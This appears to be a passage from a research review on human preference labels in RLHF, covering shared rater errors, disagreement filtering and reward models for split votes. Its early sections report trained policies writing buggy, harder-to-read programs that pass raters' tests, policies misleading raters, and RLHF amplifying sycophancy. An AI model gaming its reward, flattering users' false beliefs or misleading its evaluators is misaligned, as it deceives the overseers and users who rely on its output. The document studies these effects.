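The programming task also gives the clearest measurement of shared error. Two raters' verdicts on a program had a correlation of 0.63, but each rater's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. If raters' mistakes were independent given whether the program works, the correlation between two raters would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Wen and colleagues found a likely reason for the extra agreement. Raters checked each program with two or three simple test cases, so they missed the same bugs. After training,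 the policy wrote faulty programs that passed every test the raters thought of. The programs were also harder to read, which made raters depend more on those tests.

The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so in this part of the experiment they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest test cases. They chose this rule because it resembled what raters do, and it had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts. The result shows what would happen if a reward model learned the raters' habit, but it doesn't show that a reward model would learn it. The two reading results don't have this weakness.

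### Agreeable answers

The shared error that worries people most is a preference for sycophantic responses, which tell users what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, then estimated how much each feature raised a response's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped, though no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

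The team then tested raters directly, using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. One researcher checked those GPT-4 had suggested. For each misconception, five crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and one that persuasively agreed with them. Raters were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise, and taking a majority vote of the five did not eliminate these errors.

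Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 did the same. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeable response to a full correction 45% of the time. When the correction was a short denial without an explanation, the model preferred the agreeable response on 95% of all misconceptions.

Ordinary preference pairs will seldom be as misleading as these, because a model instructed to deceive wrote the agreeable responses and the team kept the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The policies in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were not instructed to mislead anyone. The misconceptions also vary in quality. One of the hardest is that the Weight Watchers programme is sensible and long-standing, but whether a diet programme is sensible is partly a matter of opinion.

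Still, the reward model's errors affected which responses it picked. When it picked the best of 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75% of its picks on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A perfect judge, which always picked a truthful response if there was one, would have reduced that to about 25%. With an ordinary model and smaller samples, picking responses with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Reinforcement learning increased two of the three, so the effect depends on how the developer uses the scores.

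### How a slight lean becomes a strong one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns raters' bias into sycophantic behaviour. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the chance that the starting policy agrees with it. If training reaches the best policy under the usual penalty β, their result amounts to

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (M_agree / M_correct)

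where p′ is the chance of agreeing after training. M_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and M_correct is the same average over the responses that correct the user.

Suppose raters choose a response that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time, and all responses of each kind get the same score. The two scores then differ by 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. A policy that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterwards.

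Filtering for unanimity can't correct this lean. If three raters vote independently and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, responses that agree with the user win 65% of the remaining comparisons, a margin of 0.6. Requiring three matching votes triples every margin without changing its sign. With β unchanged, the policy would now agree with the user 99% of the time. Tripling β would undo this, but only by returning the policy to the 65% agreement it had before filtering.

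Training amplifies an existing tendency to agree with the false belief. If the starting policy never agrees, p is zero and stays there. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if training is light and the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labels, the policy moves towards agreement when the average log-odds of an agreeing response beating a correcting one are positive. Agreeing responses can win most votes without meeting this condition. Suppose they win 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and 10% of the time in the tenth. They win slightly more than half of all votes, but the average log-odds are slightly below zero. Raters who firmly reject flattery in a few cases can therefore outweigh a mild preference for it in many.

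To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with the user, the team wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

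This is stronger evidence for the step from reward model to policy than for the step from raters to reward model. The experiment used no human labels, and a reward model might favour a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints from five model families. They found that base models seldom drop a stated answer when the user objects, while every post-trained checkpoint does so to some degree. But post-training also teaches models to imitate example answers, so raters' preferences may be only part of the cause.

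Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, though they did not test it. It subtracts a penalty from the score of agreeing responses when the user's belief is false. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.2 would return the policy to agreeing 20% of the time. The remedy would correct a shared error without relying on raters to disagree about it, but it needs a reliable way to recognise agreement during training.

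### Reasons for choices that raters did not make

Some developers ask raters to explain their choices in writing, so that a reviewer can check that they thought about the question. An experiment by Wu casts doubt on how much these explanations show. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed them the response they had selected and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead.

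Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four. The explanations they wrote for undetected swaps were no different in length or timing from their genuine ones. They differed in what they referred to:

| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
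| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

People defended the response they had rejected, citing details from it, in about a fifth of cases, far less than the headline figure suggests. Language models did the initial sorting, and Wu checked it by hand.

The experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are unreliable, because participants had already made their choices and a real platform would have recorded them correctly. The explanation page showed one response without the other, so the task also tested memory and willingness to contradict the website. Nine people described the trick afterwards but had never objected to it. Participants' original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is better evidence of weak labels.

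The experiment undermines the use of a plausible explanation as proof that a rater chose carefully. Raters who can explain a choice they never made can also explain one they based on length or a confident tone, and they may sincerely cite accuracy as the reason. One participant praised a substituted answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. A reviewer who checked that explanation only for signs of effort would have approved it.

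Written reasons are still useful if reviewers treat them as claims to check. The participant's explanation, for example, repeated a statement about Venus that anyone could have looked up. Vague explanations can also prompt a second look, though raters will soon learn to add details if reviewers want them. To test whether the choice itself is stable, a developer has to ask the rater to choose again, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggested, but even a perfectly stable choice may be wrong.

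### Controls that aim at the truth

On many tasks, agreement is a good sign of accuracy. Raters in the misconception experiment usually chose the correct response. In Hosking's earlier experiment, raters agreed most about whether a model had refused to answer (0.94 on Gwet's AC1), which they could tell just by reading the response. Of Gooding and Mansoor's reward models, the one trained on the highest-agreement comparisons did best on factual consistency. Agreement is least reliable when finding the error takes knowledge the raters lack or work they don't have time to do.

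Developers can try to supply both. Some of the same experiments contain evidence about whether that helps, though they weren't designed to compare the controls.

Questions with known answers catch inattention, but they catch mistakes that raters share only if the questions are hard in the same way as the real work. Raters who passed more than 97% of Hosking's attention checks still missed most of the factual errors. A better test item would be a fluent, confident response with a mistake that takes a minute to find.

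More time probably helps when raters can use it to check something. The accepted answers on the reading task are a consensus among people who had no time limit. Raters with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the policy had learned to persuade them, though they also had to contend with an argument that might favour the wrong answer. But one of the two reward models for that task was trained on data from people who had worked without a time limit, and the policy trained on it misled raters about as much as the policy trained on the other, so the extra time did not make the reward model hard to exploit.

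Allowing Hosking's crowdworkers, who were paid per pair, to look things up helped little. Skywork got better results by requiring its raters to look things up. The difference may depend on whether checking is required and whether raters are paid for the time it takes.

Experts notice faults that both crowdworkers and answer keys miss. For their benchmark of models that read images, Yasunaga and colleagues hired specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects at $250 an hour. Three specialists judged whether the reasoning in each response was sound. Every response had the right final answer, so an automatic check of the answer would have passed them all, but at least two of the three specialists rejected about 40% of them. Nobody checked the specialists' verdicts, so how often they made the same mistake is unknown.

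Having different people write the prompts and judge the responses might also help. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worst when the same person does both, as happened with HH-RLHF, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer responses that confirm it. The idea is untested, and it can't be a complete solution, because the crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions were sometimes fooled even though they hadn't written the prompts.

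Language models are a questionable substitute for independent human raters. Wu had language models choose between two responses, then told each model to reconsider because the other response was much better. Among the 13 models from several developers that were tested correctly, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. A panel of such judges could agree merely because they had all read the same confident opinion.

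The most effective control in these experiments was to replace raters' opinions with a check of whether each answer was correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their policies for correctness, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong answers misled raters far less often. This control is available only for tasks where someone can build such a check.

### Facts and tastes

A factual claim, a proof or a program can be wrong even if every rater approves of it. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on checks of correctness favours agreeable answers over true ones, somebody has specified those checks badly. A reward learned from preferences can favour agreeable answers because raters do, even if the training worked correctly. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the labels were supposed to measure.

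For questions of taste, labels can be called correct when they reflect what the intended users would choose, and a reward model can be called correct when it predicts how those users would divide. If 60% of users prefer the shorter of two poems, the other 40% haven't made a mistake, and a reward model that gives the shorter poem a 60% chance of being preferred is correct. Raters can still mislead the developer if their preferences differ from the users', or if they hurriedly choose something they would reject after more time with it. High agreement rules out neither problem, because it may only mean that the raters are similar to one another.

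Most responses raise both kinds of question. Medical advice, for example, can be true or false, and brisk or gentle. A single preference label combines these judgements, which is how an authoritative tone came to hide factual errors. Yasunaga and colleagues separated them for general prompts. Three raters said whether each response was correct and then which one they preferred. If only one response was correct, it was labelled the better one, whatever the raters preferred. Their preference decided the label only when both responses were correct or both were wrong. The benchmark has 623 pairs decided by correctness and 654, about half, decided by preference. A developer could collect training labels the same way and apply strict checks to the factual judgements without discarding anyone's preferences.

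Even judgments of taste can be tested objectively in some ways. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on poems and arguments, sometimes adding that the user had written the text or disliked it. The comments became more positive or more negative to suit the user. There is no correct opinion of a poem, but its quality doesn't depend on who is asking. A developer could test raters the same way, by changing only the user's stated opinion and checking whether the raters' choices change with it.

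Some users, however, may want the warmer comment. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive the responses labeled sycophantic. This omission matters little when the assistant confirms a false belief about medicine. It matters much more when someone shares their first poem, because the same comment can seem like flattery to one reader and encouragement to another, and only the person who asked can say which they wanted.

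## What dissenting labels contain and whom filters remove

Raters can agree because they share a mistake. They can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, because their preferences differ, but disagreement filtering treats every disagreement as a mistake. Researchers need every rater's label to find out how often a disagreement really is one. Most public preference datasets offer only one label per pair, because only one person judged it or because the developer merged the votes before release.

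In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately, so a preference is the difference between two scores. The team used about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including the contested ones that NVIDIA had left out of the main release.

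A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These totals don't separate differences in taste from rating errors. Four raters who each misjudged 12% of pairs, independently of one another, would disagree on 40% of all pairs through error alone.

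### Why raters split on a pair

To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them into categories. A pair can belong to more than one category, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (how much detail to give) | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
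| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity (how much the user already knows) | 10% | 10% |

In a typical disagreement over verbosity, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. Other disagreements arose because the task was underspecified, meaning it had more than one valid reading. For example, when a prompt told models to pretend to be a database server, one described itself as a server and the other acted as one by showing a command prompt. Refusals also divided raters, mostly in MultiPref.

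The errors category covers faults in a response, such as invented facts, that some raters may have missed and others may have considered minor. Pairs with such faults make up about 5% of all MultiPref pairs (14% of the 39% that diverge) and 6% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A developer who drops every diverging pair to remove them will discard four to seven pairs for each one that contains an error.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text, and the raters gave no reasons. A careless click on a pair whose responses differed in length would probably count as a disagreement about length. Responses also differ in length and format when raters agree, so it would help to know how often the same categories fit those pairs. The three people who checked the categories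 agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points.

The verbosity result complicates the earlier examples of raters sharing a bias towards longer responses, because raters may favor longer responses on average while many of them prefer shorter ones. Averaging their votes gives a mild preference for length, which describes neither group very well.

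This is consistent with the training experiments in which contested pairs helped little or did slight harm. A close vote is weak evidence of what the next person will want, whether the minority was careless or had different tastes.

### Reward models are just as sure about contested pairs

A good reward model should be less confident when raters disagree. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models on each dataset, once with a single merged label per pair and once with every rater's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

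| Test pairs | MultiPref, merged labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, merged labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the better response | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Preferences diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

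With merged labels, the MultiPref model was slightly more confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. Using all the labels lowered its confidence on diverging pairs to 66%, which is sensible for pairs that split raters, but it also lowered its confidence on agreed pairs to 67%. The model seems to have learned how often raters disagree in general, but not which pairs they disagree about.

A second test confirms this. It compares a pair of responses on which raters had significant preferences on both sides with a pair on which they agreed, and predicts that the pair with the smaller reward margin is the contested one. Random guessing would be right half the time. The prediction was right 44% to 49% of the time using the Llama models' margins, and 40% and 49% of the time using those of two public reward models on MultiPref. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response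 did better, so the text does contain some information about which pairs will divide people.

Training a policy on the standard scores would therefore push it towards the majority's preferred length about as strongly as towards an answer that everyone considers better. Zhang and colleagues tested only the reward models, so it is unknown how much users would notice.

They found the same decisiveness in a language model used as a judge, which declared a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where raters diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When raters were divided between a response that complied with a harmful-sounding request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model deliberately trained to refuse such requests would therefore score lower.

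Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend removing contested items from benchmarks of general ability. This is disagreement filtering, even though they criticize treating disagreement as noise. Filtering is easier to defend for a test than for training, because a test that counts right answers needs questions that have right answers. The resulting score will not measure how a model handles requests that people disagree about.

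### Weaker correlations where ratings are spread out

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more ratings of each response. They took 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan, and had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5. They then compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench.

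The best of the six, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model, had a correlation of 0.46 with the average human rating over all 750 responses. The correlation was 0.32 on the 16% of responses that divided people most, and about zero on the most divisive 4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models do worse on divisive responses because developers train them mainly on examples with high agreement.

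That explanation may be right, but the correlation would probably fall for any reward model, however its developer chose the training data. When 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is close to 3, so the most divisive responses have similar averages and there is little difference to predict. The average is also less precise when ratings vary more. And the most divisive 4% is only 30 responses, too few to distinguish a correlation of zero from one of 0.3.

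The results for the full set are harder to dismiss. One of the six highly ranked reward models had a correlation of 0.08 with people's average ratings, and four others were below 0.4. A high RewardBench score evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model can judge open-ended writing, even when the test isn't limited to divisive responses.

### Labels that may record no preference

Some dissenting labels don't reflect a settled preference. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) finds that users disagree about the better output when the prompt allows several correct answers or when the two responses are paraphrases of each other. When there are several correct answers, people may have real reasons for choosing differently. When the responses are paraphrases, many people probably have no preference but will still pick one if the form requires it.

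Ghafouri and colleagues build their argument on this second possibility. They draw on survey research from 1964, in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers, given by people who hold no opinion, are called non-attitudes. People construct other answers on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out which labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

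They looked for both problems in two datasets. PRISM contains conversations in which people scored chatbots' responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 US raters scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). They examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

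They judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Most of the rest looked like careless reading, such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the user's message. The non-attitudes all concerned small talk, such as greetings, or factual exchanges, and none involved values or taste, the questions that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most. The judging method partly produced this pattern, because it used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible. The pattern still suggests that leaving greetings out of the comparisons would be a cheap control.

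PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the team looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three such pairs.

| Request | Average harm ratings | Raters whose two scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

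The second request is the best evidence of unstable answers. Raters as a group considered its two wordings equally harmful, but more than a fifth of them changed their own scores by over 30 points. The reactor prompts are less convincing because their average scores differ by 15 points, so raters may have seen a real difference between mentioning ignored alarms and mentioning maximum power output. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are limited evidence about preference data in general.

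### A 13-point gap between steadier and less steady raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency lowers harm ratings. When they split the PluriHarms raters at the median inconsistency score, the more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. If they are right, unstable ratings will make a dataset more permissive rather than cancel out.

However, the team calculated this score by grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than by repeating or rewording them. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided that by the variation expected from drawing the same number of that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole set, which the team interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

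But Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to extremely harmful. Someone who rates five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of danger, and uses the same range on other topics will have a ratio near 1. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 90 and varies more on other topics will look much more consistent. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between people who condemn a whole topic and people who weigh each request. Having raters score the same prompts twice could show whether those who weigh each request are really less reliable.

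The study's appendix indicates that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm verdict on about 11% of prompts, which is lower than the study's main figure of 18.6%. The team repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure matches the sum of the two, but only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

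Even 11% is probably high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the verdict. Keeping a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, but the study doesn't report how many.

### Agreeing with others and agreeing with oneself

The principle behind the test still holds despite these problems. Suppose 70% of raters firmly prefer short answers, 30% firmly prefer long ones, and one additional rater chooses by flipping a coin. Everyone labels the same short-versus-long pairs twice, a week apart.

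| Rater | Agrees with another rater | Agrees with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | 70% | 100% |
| Prefers long answers | 30% | 100% |
| Flips coins | 50% | 50% |

On these pairs, a developer who removes the rater with the lowest agreement will remove one who prefers long answers before one who answers at random. Repeating the question correctly tells them apart, because the random rater will be less consistent.

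Repeating pairs to check a rater's consistency adds fairly little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's work, with at least 15 to 20 per rater. With 20 repeated pairs, a rater who chooses at random has about a 2% chance of matching 15 or more of their earlier labels, while a rater who gives the same answer 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of matching fewer than 15. The repeated pairs need to include some clear choices, because a conscientious rater may reasonably change their answer on a close one.

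This check has limits, most of which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. It passes raters who are consistently wrong, including those who always reward flattery or a confident tone. It also passes raters who understand the question differently, such as one who consistently reads "helpful" as informative and another who consistently reads it as emotionally supportive. The check is also not neutral between opinions. If the less consistent raters really are more permissive about harm, removing them will make the dataset stricter.

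The training experiments tested filters based on disagreement with other people or with a model, so they can't show whether filtering on self-consistency works. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how it affects reward models. Finding out would take repeated labels from each rater and two reward models, one trained with the unstable raters' labels and one without them.

### What happens to a taste that 30% of raters share

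Agreement-based controls differ greatly in how much of a minority taste they leave in the data. If raters in the same example were assigned to pairs at random, labels that favor long answers would make up the following shares.

| Control | Pairs kept | Labels favoring long answers | Reward margin for short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one label per pair, or every vote kept) | 100% | 30% | 0.85 |
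| Five votes, closest three kept | 100% | 16% | 1.64 |
| Three votes, unanimous pairs only | 37% | 7% | 2.54 |
| Five votes, unanimous pairs only | 17% | 1.4% | 4.24 |

The 16% is the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen raters prefer long answers. Taking the majority vote almost halves the minority's share of the labels and almost doubles the reward margin, even before anyone removes a rater or a pair.

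Removing raters with low agreement goes further, even if this taste affects only some of their work. Suppose it decides 20% of the pairs, and any two raters agree 90% of the time on the other 80%. Raters who prefer short answers will then agree with a colleague on 86% of all pairs, and those who prefer long answers on 78%. If the developer compares each rater with a colleague on 500 pairs and sets the cutoff at 82%, it will remove about 98% of the minority and fewer than 1% of the majority. On the pairs that length decides, less than 1% of the remaining labels will favor long answers. The developer will also lose the removed minority's labels on the other 80% of pairs, where they agreed with colleagues as often as the majority did.

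Keeping those labels doesn't by itself help users who like long answers. The margin favors short answers in every row of the table, so best-of-N with a standard reward model will return the short answer whenever a short and a long one are otherwise equal. Reinforcement learning does nearly the same, since with a penalty strength of 0.1, even the smallest margin multiplies the odds of a short answer by almost 5,000.

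The minority's labels matter more on pairs where the other raters have no preference. If 70% of raters choose at random between two responses and 30% always choose A, A will win about 65% of the votes. Without the 30%, the vote would be roughly tied. A reward model trained without those raters would not learn a preference that nobody opposed, such as a small group's dislike of an insulting word that the rest don't notice.

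### Which raters and which prompts stand out

Filtering is more likely to silence particular groups when opinions closely follow group membership. Li and colleagues estimated how raters' demographics, values and online experience related to their harm ratings. People who had seen more toxic behavior online or used social media more often tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ratings. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own.

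Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations such as political views with experience of toxicity. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Removing outlying raters from this pool would therefore shift its demographic mix but wouldn't remove any demographic group entirely. The traits also poorly predict how an individual will rate a prompt, so a demographically balanced pool may not include every common opinion.

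Ghafouri and colleagues found even less connection between traits and inconsistency. In PluriHarms, age, education, politics, race and psychological measures barely predicted a rater's inconsistency score, and the results for PRISM were similar. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to filter on self-consistency. However, the PluriHarms analysis had 97 raters and could have missed small differences, and it used the same doubtful theme-based measure.

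Li and colleagues recruited the PluriHarms raters online from one country, so the study can't show how opinions vary between countries. Neither study examined who fails the screening tests that companies set for paid raters. A test of whether raters match the researchers' choices could exclude different people than a test of attention or reading skill would.

Filtering more clearly narrows the range of prompts. PluriHarms raters disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. A developer who drops contested items from a safety dataset will keep plainly harmless prompts, such as weather questions, and plainly harmful ones, such as requests for help with child trafficking, but lose many of the cases in between. Those borderline cases are the most important ones for training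 a policy on when to help.

### Whose judgment the labels should record

People disagree about removing dissenting labels partly because they have different ideas of what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgment, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority to decide.

The case for removal is strongest when developers want raters to apply the company's standard to cases its researchers have no time to judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this aim in their InstructGPT paper, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." A rater who departs from that standard has made a mistake by definition. However, the relevant test is whether raters agree with the researchers, and most raters can fail it while agreeing with each other.

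When raters provide evidence about facts, the usual arguments about majorities and independence apply, and a developer can reasonably prefer raters with expertise. When they provide evidence about what the public likes, the developer needs to know what share of the public is on each side. Coyne argues that agreement is then the wrong measure of quality, because an accurate picture of a divided public will show division. Coyne counts Anthropic's 2022 project among those that use raters as sources of evidence. Its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

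The objection to filtering is strongest in the third role. If raters represent the people who will use a model and make decisions on their behalf, removing raters because they dissent destroys the reason for deferring to the group. But Coyne argues that raters can have this role only if they are a random or representative sample and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Ordinary crowdworkers meet neither condition, so a company can't claim that the public chose its model's values just because it kept every label.

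A company that screened raters for agreement with its researchers and then presented the result as the community's preferences would mislead the public about who made the decisions. Raters told only to choose the most helpful, truthful and harmless response may not know whether to apply the company's policy, their own view or their neighbors'. Coyne suggests that this confusion explains some of the low agreement in published datasets. An agreement filter would keep whichever interpretation was most common, when the developer could instead have specified whose view to apply.

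Coyne recommends handling labels differently by type of question instead of applying one rule to all of them. The categories identified by Zhang and colleagues suit this approach. A developer can settle a suspected factual error by checking it and an underspecified prompt by rewriting it. Whether to refuse a dangerous request is usually a matter of company policy, so agreement with the policy's authors is a fair test. Length, format and style are matters of taste, so the developer should keep the votes on both sides and remove only raters who can't reproduce their own answers.

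## Training on disagreement instead of removing it

Keeping every vote is only useful if the reward model can learn from the disagreement. Zhang's standard reward models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on all the votes. Several methods change the training target, or the reward model itself, so that a split vote has a different effect from a unanimous one. There is fairly good evidence that these methods represent disagreement better, but much less that they lead to better answers for users.

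### What a 3-to-2 vote teaches

Suppose five raters compare responses A and B, and three choose A. A majority label records only that A won, so training widens the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B just as it would after a 5-to-0 vote.

A soft label records the share of votes instead. The loss becomes

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is the share of raters who chose A and p is the probability the reward model gives to A. With s at 0.6, the loss is lowest when p is also 0.6, which is a reward margin of 0.41.

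Training on the five votes as separate labels gives the same average loss as training on a soft label, which is the average of the votes. Training on one vote picked at random also gives the same loss on average. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared these approaches on images that many people had classified. Soft labels and individual votes worked equally well when each image had its full set of votes, but individual votes worked better when there were only a few. A developer with three votes per pair therefore has no strong reason to average them first.

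*Beyond the Binary* keeps a single winner for each pair but adds an offset m to the loss:

−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The offset is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 3-to-2 vote and 0 for an even split. At a reward margin of 1, training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.50 for the unanimous pair and 0.31 for the 3-to-2 pair. Training with an offset never pulls the scores back together, which a soft label can do.

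A third method gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ, as if people's opinions of it followed a bell curve. The chance that someone prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The square root is the combined spread of the two responses. To predict 60%, the means must differ by 0.25 times that spread.

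| Training target | What the model learns from a 3-to-2 vote |
|---|---|
| Majority label | A is better, by as large a margin as possible |
| Soft label | A is better by 0.41 |
| Mean and spread, combined spread of 1 | A's mean is higher by 0.25 |
| Mean and spread, combined spread of 5 | A's mean is higher by 1.27 |

In one of the last two rows, most people barely care which response they get, and in the other, many people feel strongly on each side, but we can't tell them apart from the vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

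Asking how strongly people prefer a response helps. Zhang and colleagues count a difference of less than 0.5 between the two scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. With a combined spread of 1, their model predicts that 11% of raters will significantly prefer A and 4% will significantly prefer B. With a spread of 5, it predicts 48% for A and 29% for B.

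Fang and colleagues use two quality thresholds instead. Suppose a score of 0 means acceptable and 1 means good. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and the share who find it good is unchanged, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

The datasets had no such ratings, so the team used an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model to give each response one overall score. A single score can't show how much people differ, so the resulting spread probably doesn't measure human disagreement.

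### Finding the contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test of whether a model can tell contested pairs from agreed ones, using reward models that predict a spread. The score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of comparisons between a contested pair and an agreed one that the model gets right. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

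They also tested an earlier mean-and-spread method from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which learns only from which response won.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
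| Mean and spread, strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best method on each dataset raises AUROC by about 0.16. On MultiPref, that method is no less accurate than the standard model. On HelpSteer2 it is 2.4 points less accurate, though with 500 test pairs that difference could be chance. The method that uses only winners was poor at choosing the better response, which suggests that the strength ratings matter a lot.

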